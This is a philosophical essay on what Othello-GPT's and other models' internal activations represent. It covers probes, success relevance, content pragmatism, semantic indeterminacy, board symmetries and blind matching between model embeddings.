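Coelho Mollo and Millière take Othello-GPT to show that next-token prediction can give a network's activations the function of carrying information about something, in this case which squares of the board are mine, yours or empty. Information alone doesn't favour that description over one in terms of colours or legal moves, because the sequence of moves determines all of these. If the activations preserve the whole sequence, they carry full information about each. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe could then learn the rules during its own training, recover the moves from the activations and work out the board, even if the network didn't represent a board.

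The first two moves of a game show how the candidates vary:

| Moves so far | Disc on D4 | Disc on E4 | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | White, yours | Black, mine | C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| C4 | Black, yours | Black, yours | C3, C5, E3 |
| C4, C3 | White, yours | Black, mine | C2, D3, E6, F5 |

D4 changes colour with each move but always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move. E4 stays black but alternates between mine and yours. A component of the activations that stayed constant for D4 and alternated for E4 would track ownership, not colour. But another function of the same activations can track colour. Li and colleagues' more flexible probes misclassified squares, as black, white or empty, only 1.7% of the time. Covariation therefore identifies a vehicle for each candidate but does not determine which candidate the network represents.

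We also can't dismiss one candidate for being a disjunction, because each can be defined as a disjunction using the other. "Mine" is equivalent to "black with Black to move, or white with White to move", and "black" is equivalent to "mine with Black to move, or yours with White to move".

If the target had to be a direct cause, the activations would represent the moves, which are the network's only input, just as the frog's cell would represent light on its retina. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow indirect causes, which makes the board a candidate again. But this also makes the legal moves a candidate. Both lie on the same causal path, because the board determined which moves were legal and the program that generated the training games picked one of them at random.

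## The view that use and training fix the target

Causes alone don't settle whether Othello-GPT's activations represent the board or the legal moves. On another view, the target of a system's internal structure is the domain whose match with that structure explains why the system succeeds at its task. Suppose a driver finds the way around Madison with a map that also happens to match Waterbury. The driver would get lost if Madison's streets changed, but changes to Waterbury's streets would make no difference, so the map represents Madison.

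Philosophers call this kind of use exploitation. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, point out that the match needs to be only as close as the task requires. Othello-GPT, for example, might predict legal moves well without getting every disc right.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that the match itself can cause success. Their main example is place cells in the rat's brain, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one place. Cells for nearby places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity matches the layout of a maze. If a rat that already knows the maze exploits this match, distorting the pattern should make it worse at finding food, and more distortion should make it worse still.

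One could object that this experiment changes only the rat's brain, so the brain's structure explains the result and its match with the maze adds nothing. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the brain's structure explains what the rat does but not whether the rat succeeds. Success depends on the match, because the same turns would lead to food again if someone rebuilt the maze to fit the distorted pattern.

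### Two tests of exploitation

Williams divides exploitation into two questions. The first is about causal sensitivity, or whether later processing responds to the relation among the vehicles. For example, neurons might differ slightly in colour in a way that matches some relation in the world. But nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the match can't help to fix what the brain represents.

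Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In certain layers, the models add a vector to their activations, which changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the experimenters added that vector while a model was processing other countries, it pushed the output from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests, more speculatively, that a model might also respond to a relation among its vehicles, by measuring the step from "France" to "Paris" and taking the same step from "Poland".

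This wouldn't show that models respond to every such relation. For instance, researchers have found that the distances between activations for colour words reflect similarities between the colours, but they would need separate evidence that later processing responds to those distances.

The other question is whether success depends on how well the internal relation matches this domain in particular, which is called success relevance. Shea applies a test of this kind to an experiment in which people learned to turn one cartoon bird into another by adjusting its legs and neck. Distances between patterns of brain activity matched how much the birds differed in leg and neck length combined. They also matched differences in leg length alone, but less directly. Shea reasons that a closer match with leg length would help people do the task, but a closer match with the combined difference would help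 more, and a closer match with the overall size of the picture would hardly help. The combined difference is therefore the best candidate for what the distances represent.

On this view, the target is the domain that directly explains success, even when a proxy that usually varies with it fits more accurately. Suppose the joint activity of a rat's place cells matched differences in light intensity better than it matched distances. Shea would still favour distance, because the rat gets to food by travelling through space, and light could explain its success only by varying with location.

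### Using single states or relations among them

Even when a structure matches a domain, a system may use only the structure's individual states and not the relations among them. Artiga draws this distinction to clarify what counts as a structural representation, but it also affects which targets are eligible.

A cell in the cricket's ear switches on for ultrasound. In Artiga's version, the cell fires 50 times as fast when it is on as when it is off. If a drug raised that to 100 times, and the cell still switched on and off at the right moments, the cricket would escape from bats just as well. The cricket uses each state of the cell, but not the relation between the two firing rates.

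Bees that learn to associate a colour with nectar use a relation. The link in the bee's brain is useful because that colour and nectar have a lasting link in the world. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees there learn to associate pink with nectar, and when the paint disappears they do worse than bees that learned to associate yellow with nectar in a field of sunflowers.

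Shea and Williams are stricter and require some later process to respond to the relation itself. Artiga thinks the bee's learning probably fails that test. The timing of signals in the brain may pass it. According to one hypothesis, cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in step when the same object is both yellow and round, and other cells detect the match in timing.

If a system uses its states only one at a time, those states can represent individual items, but a match between the relations among states and the relations among items gives us no reason to think the system represents the relations too. For example, Shea notes that honeybees respond to one dance at a time and don't compare it with others. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that in Millikan's theory the function of the dances alone fixes their content. Once function has assigned a direction to each dance,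 an isomorphism between dances and directions follows.

The distinction matters for Othello-GPT because a board has a geometry as well as discs. D4, for example, is next to C4 and lies on a diagonal between C3 and E5. Suppose later layers predict C3 whenever they detect "yours" on D4 and "mine" on E5, and training has set up a separate connection for every such combination. The network would then use the state of each square, so discs could be targets, but it wouldn't use any relation among its activations that mirrors the layout of the board. Even if the activations for neighbouring squares were close together, that wouldn't be evidence that they represent the squares as neighbours.

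To show that the relations among the activations affect the network's predictions, researchers would have to disturb those relations while each activation continued to track its own square, and find that predictions got worse. Artiga says that claims about structure in neural networks generally still need this kind of evidence. Li and colleagues changed the disc on one square and watched the predictions change, which tests only single states.

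### How training sets the task

Success relevance depends on what counts as success, and we can describe the same behaviour as several different tasks. A language model that outputs "Warsaw" might be answering a question about Poland or continuing a text in the most likely way. If we could choose whichever description we liked, we could also choose the target.

Shea's solution is to look at the process that made the behaviour persist, which could be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's own contribution to keeping an organism alive. An outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped establish or reinforce the behaviour, as catching food did for the frog. For a neural network, the natural process to look at is training. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly say that the function of a network's weights depends on their role in reducing the training loss.

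In next-token prediction, the loss for each token is

loss = −log p(actual next token),

where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. If a text continues with "Warsaw" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.98, the loss is about 0.02. If the model gave it 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The formula compares the prediction only with the text, so a true answer gains nothing from being true if the text says something else.

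Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human feedback can add functions that involve the world. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores are used to reward the language model. Williams concludes that models trained this way can have the task of giving true answers, while models trained only to predict text have the task of giving probable ones.

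Williams illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while, few people hear about the move, and most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it also still outputs "Warsaw". The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

So two models could have the same internal states and produce the same word, but only one would be making a mistake, because they were trained differently. The example also shows that a model can still predict text successfully if the world changes but the text stays the same.

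Human feedback, though, rewards truth only indirectly, by rewarding what people judge to be true. If the people comparing answers hadn't heard about Kraków, they would have preferred "Warsaw" too. Williams can reply that people's judgments were mostly right during training, and that they often preferred answers because those answers were true. But that reply depends on how the feedback actually worked. Where people couldn't tell true answers from convincing ones, training would have rewarded convincing answers.

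Othello-GPT's standard of success comes from its training games, not from the official rules. Suppose a bug in the program that generated the games had stopped discs from flipping along diagonals. Training would then have rewarded moves legal in the faulty game, even if everyone involved believed the network was learning Othello.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a problem for relying on history, the case of a system that has the right internal organization but lacks the right history. If someone typed in random weights and by chance produced an exact copy of Othello-GPT, the copy would make the same predictions. But no training would have given it a task, so on this view it would have no targets. O'Brien's argument for relying on structure was meant to avoid such differences between internally identical systems. A defender of history can accept the result and say that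 the copy's predictions count as successes only by our standards. Its states could acquire targets later, if feedback began to reinforce what it does.

### When two matches explain the same success

The main difficulty for this view is that, even when we agree on the task, more than one explanation of what the network's activations match can fit it. Othello-GPT's task is to predict the next move in games of random legal moves. One explanation of its success is that its activations match the board, and later layers use them to work out which moves are legal. Another is that its activations match the legal moves, which the network works out from the move record without keeping track of a board.

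Williams acknowledges the same problem for language models trained only on text. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, a model might start from the real capitals and adjust its answer to include a likely mistake. Or it might rely directly on which names tend to appear together. We can't tell which it does just from knowing that its task is to predict text. Williams proposes to find out by editing the activations so that they fit one pattern better than the other.

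When we use the test of success relevance to decide between the board and the legal moves, it favours the legal moves too easily. Suppose Black has opened on C4, it is White's turn, and later layers work out the legal moves from a board held in the activations. The table shows what would happen if one square of that board were wrong.

| Board held in the activations | Squares wrong | Moves the network would treat as legal |
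|---|---|---|
| The true board | 0 | C3, C5 and E3 |
| C4 wrongly empty | 1 | C3, C5 and E3 |
| D4 wrongly empty | 1 | C5 and E3 |

Both errors damage the match with the board equally, but only the error on D4 makes the prediction worse, because it would lead the network to give little or no probability to C3, which White plays a third of the time. Success on this move therefore depends more closely on matching the legal moves than on matching the board. But we assumed that the network uses a board to work out the legal moves, and the test picks out only the legal moves.

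### Ways to choose between the explanations

One reply is to prefer the most direct explanation. Shea requires a match to play an "unmediated" role in explaining success, which rules out a match that helps only because its target is correlated with something else that explains the success. Millikan similarly appeals to the "most proximal" explanation of how a representation helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce. For Othello-GPT as a whole, this rule favours the legal moves, because the discs affect the training score only by determining which moves are legal. For a language model trained only on text, it favours patterns in text over real capital cities for a similar reason.

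Applied this way, the rule would exclude intermediate steps. Shea instead asks what each part of a system contributes to the whole. Human vision can represent an object's size, shape and speed as steps toward recognizing it as a fly. By the same reasoning, Othello-GPT's earlier layers could represent discs while its later layers represent legal moves. But we can say this only if we already know that the network works in those steps.

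Another reply draws on Shea's argument that if later processing treats two internal states differently, we usually explain more by giving them different contents. The true board and the board with C4 missing allow the same moves, so if later layers respond differently to the two, that is some reason to think the activations represent more than the legal moves. It isn't conclusive, because the difference might be a trace of the order of play that doesn't help the network predict.

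A third reply is to prefer the most unified explanation, the one that accounts for success across the widest range of cases. Shea applies this idea to the internal states that animals and people use to choose the larger of two groups. These states vary with the number of objects and, to some extent, with their total area. Number is the better candidate for what the states represent because it explains why the same states are useful for many kinds of objects.

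This reply is the strongest argument that the network represents the board, provided that the network has a separate vehicle for each square. At the start of the game, the opponent's disc on D4 makes C4 and D3 legal. After Black opens on C4, the opponent's disc on D4 makes C3 legal instead. In other positions it may make no move legal. If a vehicle is active in all these positions, we can describe it briefly as representing the opponent's disc on D4. To describe it only in terms of legal moves, we would need a long list of moves and the conditions under which each one is legal.

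The argument fails if the network has no such vehicle. Othello-GPT might instead have learned many separate shortcuts, each using a few features of the move record to predict one legal move. A probe could still recover the disc on D4 by combining information from those shortcuts, but mentioning the disc would no longer simplify the explanation of what any one of them does. Which explanation is most unified therefore depends on what the network's parts are and how later layers combine them.

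Even a complete account of the parts may leave more than one consistent description. Shea discusses a brain area that helps monkeys judge coloured, moving dots. One of its states could mean either that most of the dots are red or that red is the dominant colour. Another could mean either that the reward depends on the colour of most dots or that it depends on the dominant colour. We can interpret both states in terms of most dots or both in terms of dominant colour, but mixing the two explains the monkey's choices poorly.

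The Othello board can similarly be described in more than one way, as long as we use the same scheme throughout. We can say that C3 is legal because D4 is yours and E5 is mine, or because D4 is black, E5 is white and it is White's turn. Shea expects less of this indeterminacy in systems with more interacting parts, but accepts what remains, since a simple system may do nothing that distinguishes one content from a closely related one.

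## The view that there need be no single target

Shea accepts that facts about use and training are sometimes compatible with a few closely related targets. Other philosophers think this is normal and see little wrong with it. One view is that the choice of target depends partly on what a researcher wants to explain. Another is that a single state can really have several contents at once.

### Content as a gloss

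Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, divides the explanation of a mental ability into two parts, the theory proper and a gloss. The theory proper describes the mathematical function the mechanism computes, the steps it takes to compute it, and the facts about its surroundings that make the result useful. The gloss is an informal description that links the mathematics to the ability being explained. Everyday content, such as "represents an edge", appears only in the gloss.

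One of Egan's examples is a filter that David Marr proposed for an early stage of vision. Its input, I, is a grid of numbers for the brightness of each point in the image on the retina. The filter computes

∇²G ∗ I,

where G is a bell-shaped curve, ∇² adds up its second derivatives in the two directions of the image, and ∗ means sliding the result across the image and taking a weighted sum at each point. In effect, the filter blurs the image slightly and measures how quickly the slope of the brightness changes. Its output crosses zero where brightness changes sharply.

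When sharp changes appear in the same place at several degrees of blur, there is usually a physical boundary there, so the filter helps people see where things are. But the filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or as part of the system for hearing. For Egan, the content that stays the same in all these settings is mathematical, in that the filter's inputs and outputs represent numbers.

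A state usually correlates with several things, and the best gloss depends on the question we want to answer. Egan applies this to the frog in the discussion of a *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. We might interpret the cell's firing as "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, as "food" to explain how the mechanism helps it survive, or as "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works.

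Egan also imagines a visual mechanism that responds to edges on Earth, and an exact copy on another planet that responds to shadows and helps creatures there see. A textbook for both planets could describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. That description would be accurate, but readers in the example find it unhelpful because they want to know how creatures on their own planet see.

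### The function and the gloss for Othello-GPT

We can divide an explanation of Othello-GPT in the same way. Its function takes a list of moves and returns a probability for each of the 60 tokens. For random games, it divides the probability almost equally among the legal next moves. "Legal" is only shorthand for a rule about lists of tokens, which we could state without mentioning a game. For example, if the list contains only C4, the rule gives C3, C5 and E3 a probability of one third each.

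The theory proper also has to describe the steps in between. Suppose a weighted sum of the activations, z, is positive when the disc on D4 is mine and negative when it is yours, and later layers use z to calculate the probability of C3. The theory would describe how the network computes z from the moves and what the later layers do with it. The gloss would be that z represents who owns the disc on D4.

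| Part of the explanation | Marr's filter | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Function | From a grid of numbers to a measure of how sharply they change | From a list of tokens to 60 probabilities |
| Facts about the surroundings | Sharp changes in brightness often lie along physical boundaries | The lists record Othello games, and z varies with who owns the disc on D4 |
| Gloss | It represents edges | It represents discs as mine or yours |

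An 8-by-8 panel of lamps could switch between red and green by the same rules that flip Othello discs, and someone could record which lamp comes on next using the same 60 tokens. A network trained on the same lists as Othello-GPT, in the same order and from the same starting weights, would end up identical to it. Only the two networks' surroundings would differ, and we would describe one as representing discs and the other as representing lamps.

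The view leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Discs and lamps correspond to the same function of the token list, so the mathematics can't distinguish them. But the colour of the disc on D4, its owner, and whether C3 is legal are three different functions of that list. In the first two moves of the earlier example, the disc on D4 changed colour twice and was "yours" throughout. Which of these functions the network computes along the way, and which ones later layers use, are facts about its mechanism that don't depend on anyone's interests. The choice of gloss is free only if the network computes and uses more than one of them.

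### Whether a gloss can be false

If researchers choose contents for convenience, the claim that a network models the board might seem little more than advertising. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk describes Egan's gloss as a way for researchers to market their work, governed only by pragmatic principles, and argues that content plays a larger role in explanation.

But a gloss can still be wrong about the facts. Egan requires the system to use the state in a way that helps with the task, so correlation isn't enough. "Othello-GPT models the weather" fails because the network's activations don't vary with the weather. "Othello-GPT models the board" would be misleading if the network worked out the legal moves without computing anything that tracked individual squares. When the facts support two glosses equally, neither is false, and they can differ only in how useful they are.

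A particular state can also be mistaken relative to a task. In dim light, Marr's filter may respond to a shadow as it would to the edge of an object. It still computes the same function, but Egan counts the result as a misrepresentation because we are asking how people see where things are. Similarly, if Othello-GPT gives an illegal move a high probability, every multiplication inside it may still be correct. We call the output an error because we are asking how well the network predicts legal moves.

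Shea thinks the facts narrow the choice further than this. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects to Shea's rule that content comes from the most direct explanation of success. The firing of the frog's cell correlates with flies, small dark moving things and nutritious objects. Egan argues that the nutritional explanation is more direct only because we have already described the task as getting food, and that a preference for simple explanations is a fact about us.

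Shea replies with the example of a rat that sets off from one place in a maze and finds food. One of its place cells fires at that place, where there is also a black dot on the floor. The rat's behaviour is reinforced because setting off from that place leads it to the food, and the dot contributes nothing to this. Similarly, only an object's mass tips a set of scales, even if heavier objects are usually larger.

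This seems right about the dot, and it shows that the preference for direct explanations can reflect a real causal difference. But that preference doesn't always leave only one candidate, as Shea grants for the fly and the flying nutritious object.

Egan also argues that explanations don't need content. We can explain the frog's success by saying that the cell fires when food is at a certain spot and makes the tongue dart there. Shea answers that such correlations don't determine which outcomes count as successes, whereas the history that reinforced the behaviour does. But we could add that history to the explanation without using the word "represents". So their disagreement about whether explanations need content matters less for choosing a target than their disagreement about how far causal facts narrow the options.

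A different worry concerns the vehicles, which Egan regards as real even though their contents depend on a gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these two commitments "uneasy bedfellows". One reason for unease is that researchers need a candidate content to find the vehicle in Othello-GPT, where they find the weighted sum z by training a probe on boards already labelled "mine" and "yours". The labels therefore influence which vehicles researchers notice. But they don't determine what z does, since researchers who have found z can change it and measure the effect on the output without using the labels.

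### Several contents at once

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, takes indeterminacy to be a real feature of some representations. On this view, if a state meets a theory's conditions for having several contents, it has all of them. The conditions still rule out other contents. On a crude theory in which a thought represents whatever helped to cause it, the thought that one's mother is tall might represent both her height and the Christmas visit that prompted it, but it wouldn't represent the first moon landing, which played no part in causing it.

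Bergman rejects the objection that attributing many contents to a state explains nothing, pointing to what we want content for: to set a standard of correctness, to make sense of behaviour, and to specify what a state carries information about. The frog's cell can represent both a speck and an insect. Its firing is better evidence of a speck, since anything small and dark sets it off, but snapping makes more sense if there is an insect. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the cell's state is correct as a representation of a speck but incorrect as a representation of an insect. Together, the two contents explain why the frog snapped and why it went hungry.

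The same approach can help explain Othello-GPT's behavior. Suppose the activations wrongly mark C4 as empty after Black opens there. The predicted legal moves are still correct. If the activations represent both the board and the legal moves, they misrepresent the board but represent the moves correctly. We can then explain why this prediction succeeds and expect errors in positions where the disc on C4 affects which moves are legal.

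Bergman accepts that this makes correctness a matter of degree, while philosophers usually treat truth as all or nothing. Bergman responds that correctness and truth may differ, especially for states that aren't like sentences. The several contents must also be compatible, because a state that represented both "an insect is there" and "no insect is there" couldn't guide behaviour as the theory requires.

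A harder problem is deciding which contents to exclude. The basic theory that Bergman tests would also let the cell represent the image on the frog's retina, which most theorists consider implausible. Bergman leaves open whether to accept this or adopt a stricter theory. In Othello-GPT, the list of moves corresponds to the retinal image. If the list counts as a content alongside the board, then "the network models the board" may be true, but it no longer conflicts with "the network only models the record of moves". To learn anything from either claim, we would need to know what each content helps to explain.

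A vehicle can also have several contents because it has several uses. A honeybee's dance represents both the direction and the distance of nectar, because different features of the dance guide different aspects of the other bees' flight. These contents don't compete, so the dance's content isn't indeterminate. Bergman cites work by Millikan and by Björnsson as precedents for giving one vehicle more than one content.

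It is less clear that a single feature has several contents when it has several uses. Suppose Othello-GPT has a state that is active only when the opponent has a disc on C4. One part of the network uses this state to find moves that would flip the disc, and another uses it only to rule out C4 as a next move, since the square is occupied. The content "yours" suits both uses, because a square with an opponent's disc is always occupied, so we need not assign the state a separate content, "occupied", for the second. Shea reasons similarly about the frog. If its cell served several purposes, that would favour one less specific content, such as "little black thing". The argument for several contents is strongest when no single content makes sense of all the uses.

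Shea himself tolerates less indeterminacy. Even the word "fly" is imprecise, since it might cover only true flies or other flying invertebrates as well. Shea considers two ways to describe the remaining indeterminacy but doesn't choose between them. The state could have each of the closely related contents, or one content that human words are too precise to express.

### Harmless and harmful indeterminacy

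Suppose two explanations assign different contents to a network's states, and both fit everything it did in training. This indeterminacy is harmless if both predict the same behaviour for every input we care about, which may include many that never appeared in training, and harmful otherwise.

Bergman discusses the philosopher Manolo Martínez's example of a speck that flies past too fast for any frog to catch. Many rules could relate the frog's states to positions of specks. Some of these rules agree on every speck that frogs have caught but disagree on this one, so past success gives no reason to prefer one of them. Bergman compares this to "quus", a rule invented by Saul Kripke that gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

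The frog's wiring determines where its tongue goes, so we can predict the movement without deciding which position its state represents. With the calculator, by contrast, we need to know whether it adds or "quadds" to predict whether it will answer 125 or 5 when we enter 68 and 57.

More generally, once we know a mechanism completely, assigning different content to its states can't change what we predict it will do. Egan makes the related point that the theory proper predicts a device's behaviour in any environment, including ones where the device fails. Two explanations predict different behaviour only if they also make different assumptions about the mechanism. Harmful indeterminacy is therefore a gap in our knowledge of the mechanism. Experiments can help fill it, though they may not leave just one explanation. Harmless indeterminacy can still affect whether we call something a mistake,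 as when the frog snaps at a pellet.

Choosing between discs and lamps is harmless because it makes no difference to any list of tokens, but choosing between a board and a set of shortcuts may be harmful. Millière and Buckner describe research suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together give reliable predictions. Such rules might work in ordinary random games but fail on a lopsided position that random play almost never produces, where a network that updated a full board would still find the legal moves. The two explanations may be interchangeable if R contains only ordinary random games, but not if someone wants to use the network on unusual positions.

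Language models provide a real example. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the training statements. They may have detected something that merely accompanied truth among those statements, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. Both "true" and "like a sentence on Wikipedia" could fit the training statements, but anyone who trusted the label "true" would have misread the negations more often than not.

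## Can structure alone pick out the right mapping?

Researchers who compare two structures usually choose the domain and the relations first, so the invented relations in Newman's argument aren't a problem for them. Several mappings can still fit equally well if a structure has symmetries. Not every structure does, so we have to check each case.

### The four orientations of an Othello board

Suppose someone replaces the 60 Othello tokens with the numbers 1 to 60 in random order and gives us millions of random games written in those numbers. We know the rules of Othello and want to work out which number stands for which square.

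A square board has eight symmetries: four rotations (counting no turn) and four reflections. Othello starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4, and only four of the symmetries leave that position unchanged. The table shows what each of these four does to a game that begins C4, C3.

| Symmetry | C4, C3 becomes | Tokens that keep their square |
|---|---|---|
| No change | C4, C3 | 60 |
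| Half-turn | F5, F6 | 0 |
| Reflection in the diagonal from A1 to H8 | D3, C3 | 6 |
| Reflection in the diagonal from A8 to H1 | E6, F6 | 6 |

All four symmetries turn legal games into legal games, because the rules depend only on which squares lie in line and whose discs are on them. The other four don't, since a quarter-turn, for example, moves a legal opening at C4 to D6 or E3, where Black can't open. Counting how often each game occurs doesn't help, because in random play a game is exactly as likely as its half-turned copy.

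So even if we learn everything we can from the games, at least four ways of assigning numbers to squares remain. If we pick one of the four at random, it will fit every game perfectly but label only 18 of the 60 squares correctly on average, or 30%. One fact from outside the games, such as which number stands for C4, would be enough to choose among the four, because the three wrong assignments all give C4 a different number.

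The games don't contain the names of the colours either. They show which player moved first, but not that this player has the black discs. If we swapped the words "black" and "white" throughout the rules and the starting position, every record would stay the same. With four orientations and two ways to name the colours, at least eight descriptions of the board fit equally well. We can't work out from move sequences alone which opening square is C4 or which player is Black. Describing discs as mine or yours avoids the problem with colour names, but not the one with orientation.

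Othello-GPT learned from the same kind of record, so if its activations match the board in one orientation, they match it in all four. Random differences from training might make one orientation fit slightly better, but that wouldn't make it the correct one. Researchers know which probe reads D4 only because they know which token the programmers used for each square. That assignment causally links the tokens to the board, much as the weather station's readings were causally linked to the seasons.

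Games between people could be less symmetrical if players preferred one of the four opening squares. But we could use that preference to identify the square only if we already knew which one players preferred.

### Matching one network to another

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models to predict Othello moves and reported up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". They matched the models to each other by fitting maps between the final-layer activations of two models at a time, then measured how closely the results lined up. They did not match the activations to a board, which the board's symmetry would make impossible without known pairs, except by luck. The maps they fitted without known pairs gave cosine similarities from 72.6% to 97.2% across seven pairs of models. The 99% figure appears in the paper's abstract and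 introduction, but no table of results supports it.

These scores are good evidence that different models learn similar structures from the same games, but much weaker evidence that those structures represent the board. Models that all kept only a summary of the moves would match each other too. Similarly, two copies of a street map with the names removed match perfectly, but we can't tell from the match which city they show or which way is north.

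In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) compared the structures that a single network learned for two versions of Othello. The second, Iago, has the same rules but shuffled tokens, so the token for C4 in the ordinary game stands for a different square in Iago. They trained the network on 20 million games of each version, then trained linear probes to classify each square as mine, yours or empty.

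Each probe reads a property such as "C3 is mine" along one direction in the activations. The directions for the two games were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. When Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to fit the other as well as possible, the similarity rose to 0.98. Shuffled probes reached 0.68 the same way, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has many free parameters. The researchers also gave the network an ordinary game and applied a single rotation to its activations partway through. The network then predicted the moves of the matching Iago game almost perfectly, except when they rotated the last layer.

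The two internal structures are very nearly isomorphic, and the network uses them in the same way. But Chawla and colleagues calculated the rotation from ordinary games paired with their translations into Iago, not from structure alone. They could have translated the games in three other ways. For example, combining their shuffle with a half-turn of the board gives a different shuffle that produces the same Iago games equally often. Nothing in the training data favours the translation they chose, so a rotation should fit the others about as well.

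The directions for two games can fit closely after rotation even when the games have different rules. In another variant, DelFlank, players remove the discs they trap instead of flipping them, and can move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. The directions for DelFlank and ordinary Othello still reached a similarity above 0.90 in most layers. Sharing an 8-by-8 board with three possible states for each square seems to be enough for a close fit.

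### Rotated worlds

Earlier work on language models used rotation as a test. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, had learned how direction words relate to each other. They gave it small grids of 0s, each containing a single 1. They labelled some grids in the prompt with directions such as "north" and "east", then asked the model to name directions that the examples left out, such as "south".

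GPT-3 might have memorized similar grids from the internet. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also rotated all the labels by the same angle, so that "north" might mean the right-hand side of the grid. In a third version, they assigned the labels at random. One of GPT-3's three most likely answers was correct 60% of the time with the true labels, 61% with the rotated labels and 9% with the random ones. Colour names followed the same pattern, with 34%, 36% and 13%.

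The relations that GPT-3 had learned between direction words fit a rotated world as well as the real one, and the examples in the prompt determined which world the words applied to. Patel and Pavlick compare this to being lost in the woods. Once somebody points north, you know which way south is. If that person points east by mistake, you use the same reasoning and conclude that west is south.

### Matching without examples

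Compass directions and game boards are unusually regular. Researchers have tried to match less regular domains "blind", without giving the program any correct pairs.

In one such experiment, reported in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) asked 426 people with typical colour vision to rate how different the two colours in a pair looked. The pairs came from a set of 93 colours. The language model GPT-4 rated the same pairs from their written colour codes. A program then searched for the one-to-one matching between the people's colours and GPT-4's that best preserved the ratings, without any information about which colour was which.

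The search paired 91.4% of the colours correctly, compared with about 1% by chance. The researchers repeated it with an older model, with two standard numerical descriptions of colour (LAB and RGB), and with people who have red-green colour blindness. For each comparison, they also calculated an ordinary correlation, which takes the correct pairing as given.

| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation under the correct pairing | Colours paired correctly by the blind search |
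|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB has nearly as high a correlation as GPT-4, but the search got almost all of LAB's colours wrong. A structure can fit well under the correct pairing and fit equally well or better under a wrong one.

Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan (2026), in *RankAlign*, work out when the correct pairing must win. Suppose two models each give a similarity for every pair of classes, such as cats and dogs or cats and aeroplanes. For each model, we rank these pairs from least to most similar and call the ranks R₁ and R₂. A candidate pairing π, which assigns each class in the first model to one in the second, then gets the score

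score(π) = Σ R₁(i, j) × R₂(π(i), π(j)),

where the sum covers all pairs of classes i and j. Suppose there are at least three classes, no two similarities within a model are equal, and both models put the pairs in the same order under the correct pairing. Then the correct pairing scores higher than any other. The ring of seasons doesn't meet these conditions, because all its neighbouring pairs are equally close.

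Real models never agree completely. Let e measure how much the two models' ranks differ under the correct pairing, and let d measure how much one model's ranks change when we relabel its classes, for instance by swapping cats and dogs. Zhao and colleagues prove that a wrong relabelling can win only if

d ≤ 2e.

A half-turn of the Othello board gives a d of 0, so the wrong orientation fits as well as the right one even if the models agree perfectly. Swapping cats and dogs probably gives a small d, because both resemble much the same things, so a small disagreement between the models could cause cats to be matched with dogs.

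Results for images are consistent with this. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, averaged a vision model's activations over many images of each class and a language model's over several descriptions of each class. With ten classes, they could check every possible pairing. Using their best vision model, trained on images alone, they paired up to 80% of the classes correctly on one dataset and 100% on another. Accuracy fell as they added classes. For the larger tests, they used the correct pairing to choose classes on which the two models agreed well, so those results show what is possible in favourable cases.

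Zhao and colleagues later paired 79% of 100 classes correctly by comparing ranks, compared with 15% for the method of Schnaus and colleagues on the same task. The search used no pairs, but the vision model in this test was CLIP, which had been trained on a great many images paired with their captions. On chest X-rays, accuracy ranged from 23% to 65%, depending on the vision model.

Blind matching can work better when both models process text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a program to translate one text model's vectors into another's, using different texts for each model. For one pair of models, comparing translated vectors identified the right text among 8,192 candidates 99% of the time, while comparing untranslated vectors almost never did. On medical records, accuracy fell to 60% for that pair and was 1% for another. Training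 was unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to train the program several times and keep the best run.

### When the best fit is wrong

A blind search can fail because the program missed the best fit or because the best fit is itself wrong. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, tried to separate these possibilities. They split a large collection of captioned photographs in half and fitted maps between vision and language models using photographs from one half and captions from the other, so that no photograph's own caption was present. They counted a run as a failure if, on average, more than 5% of captions in a later test ranked above a photograph's true caption.

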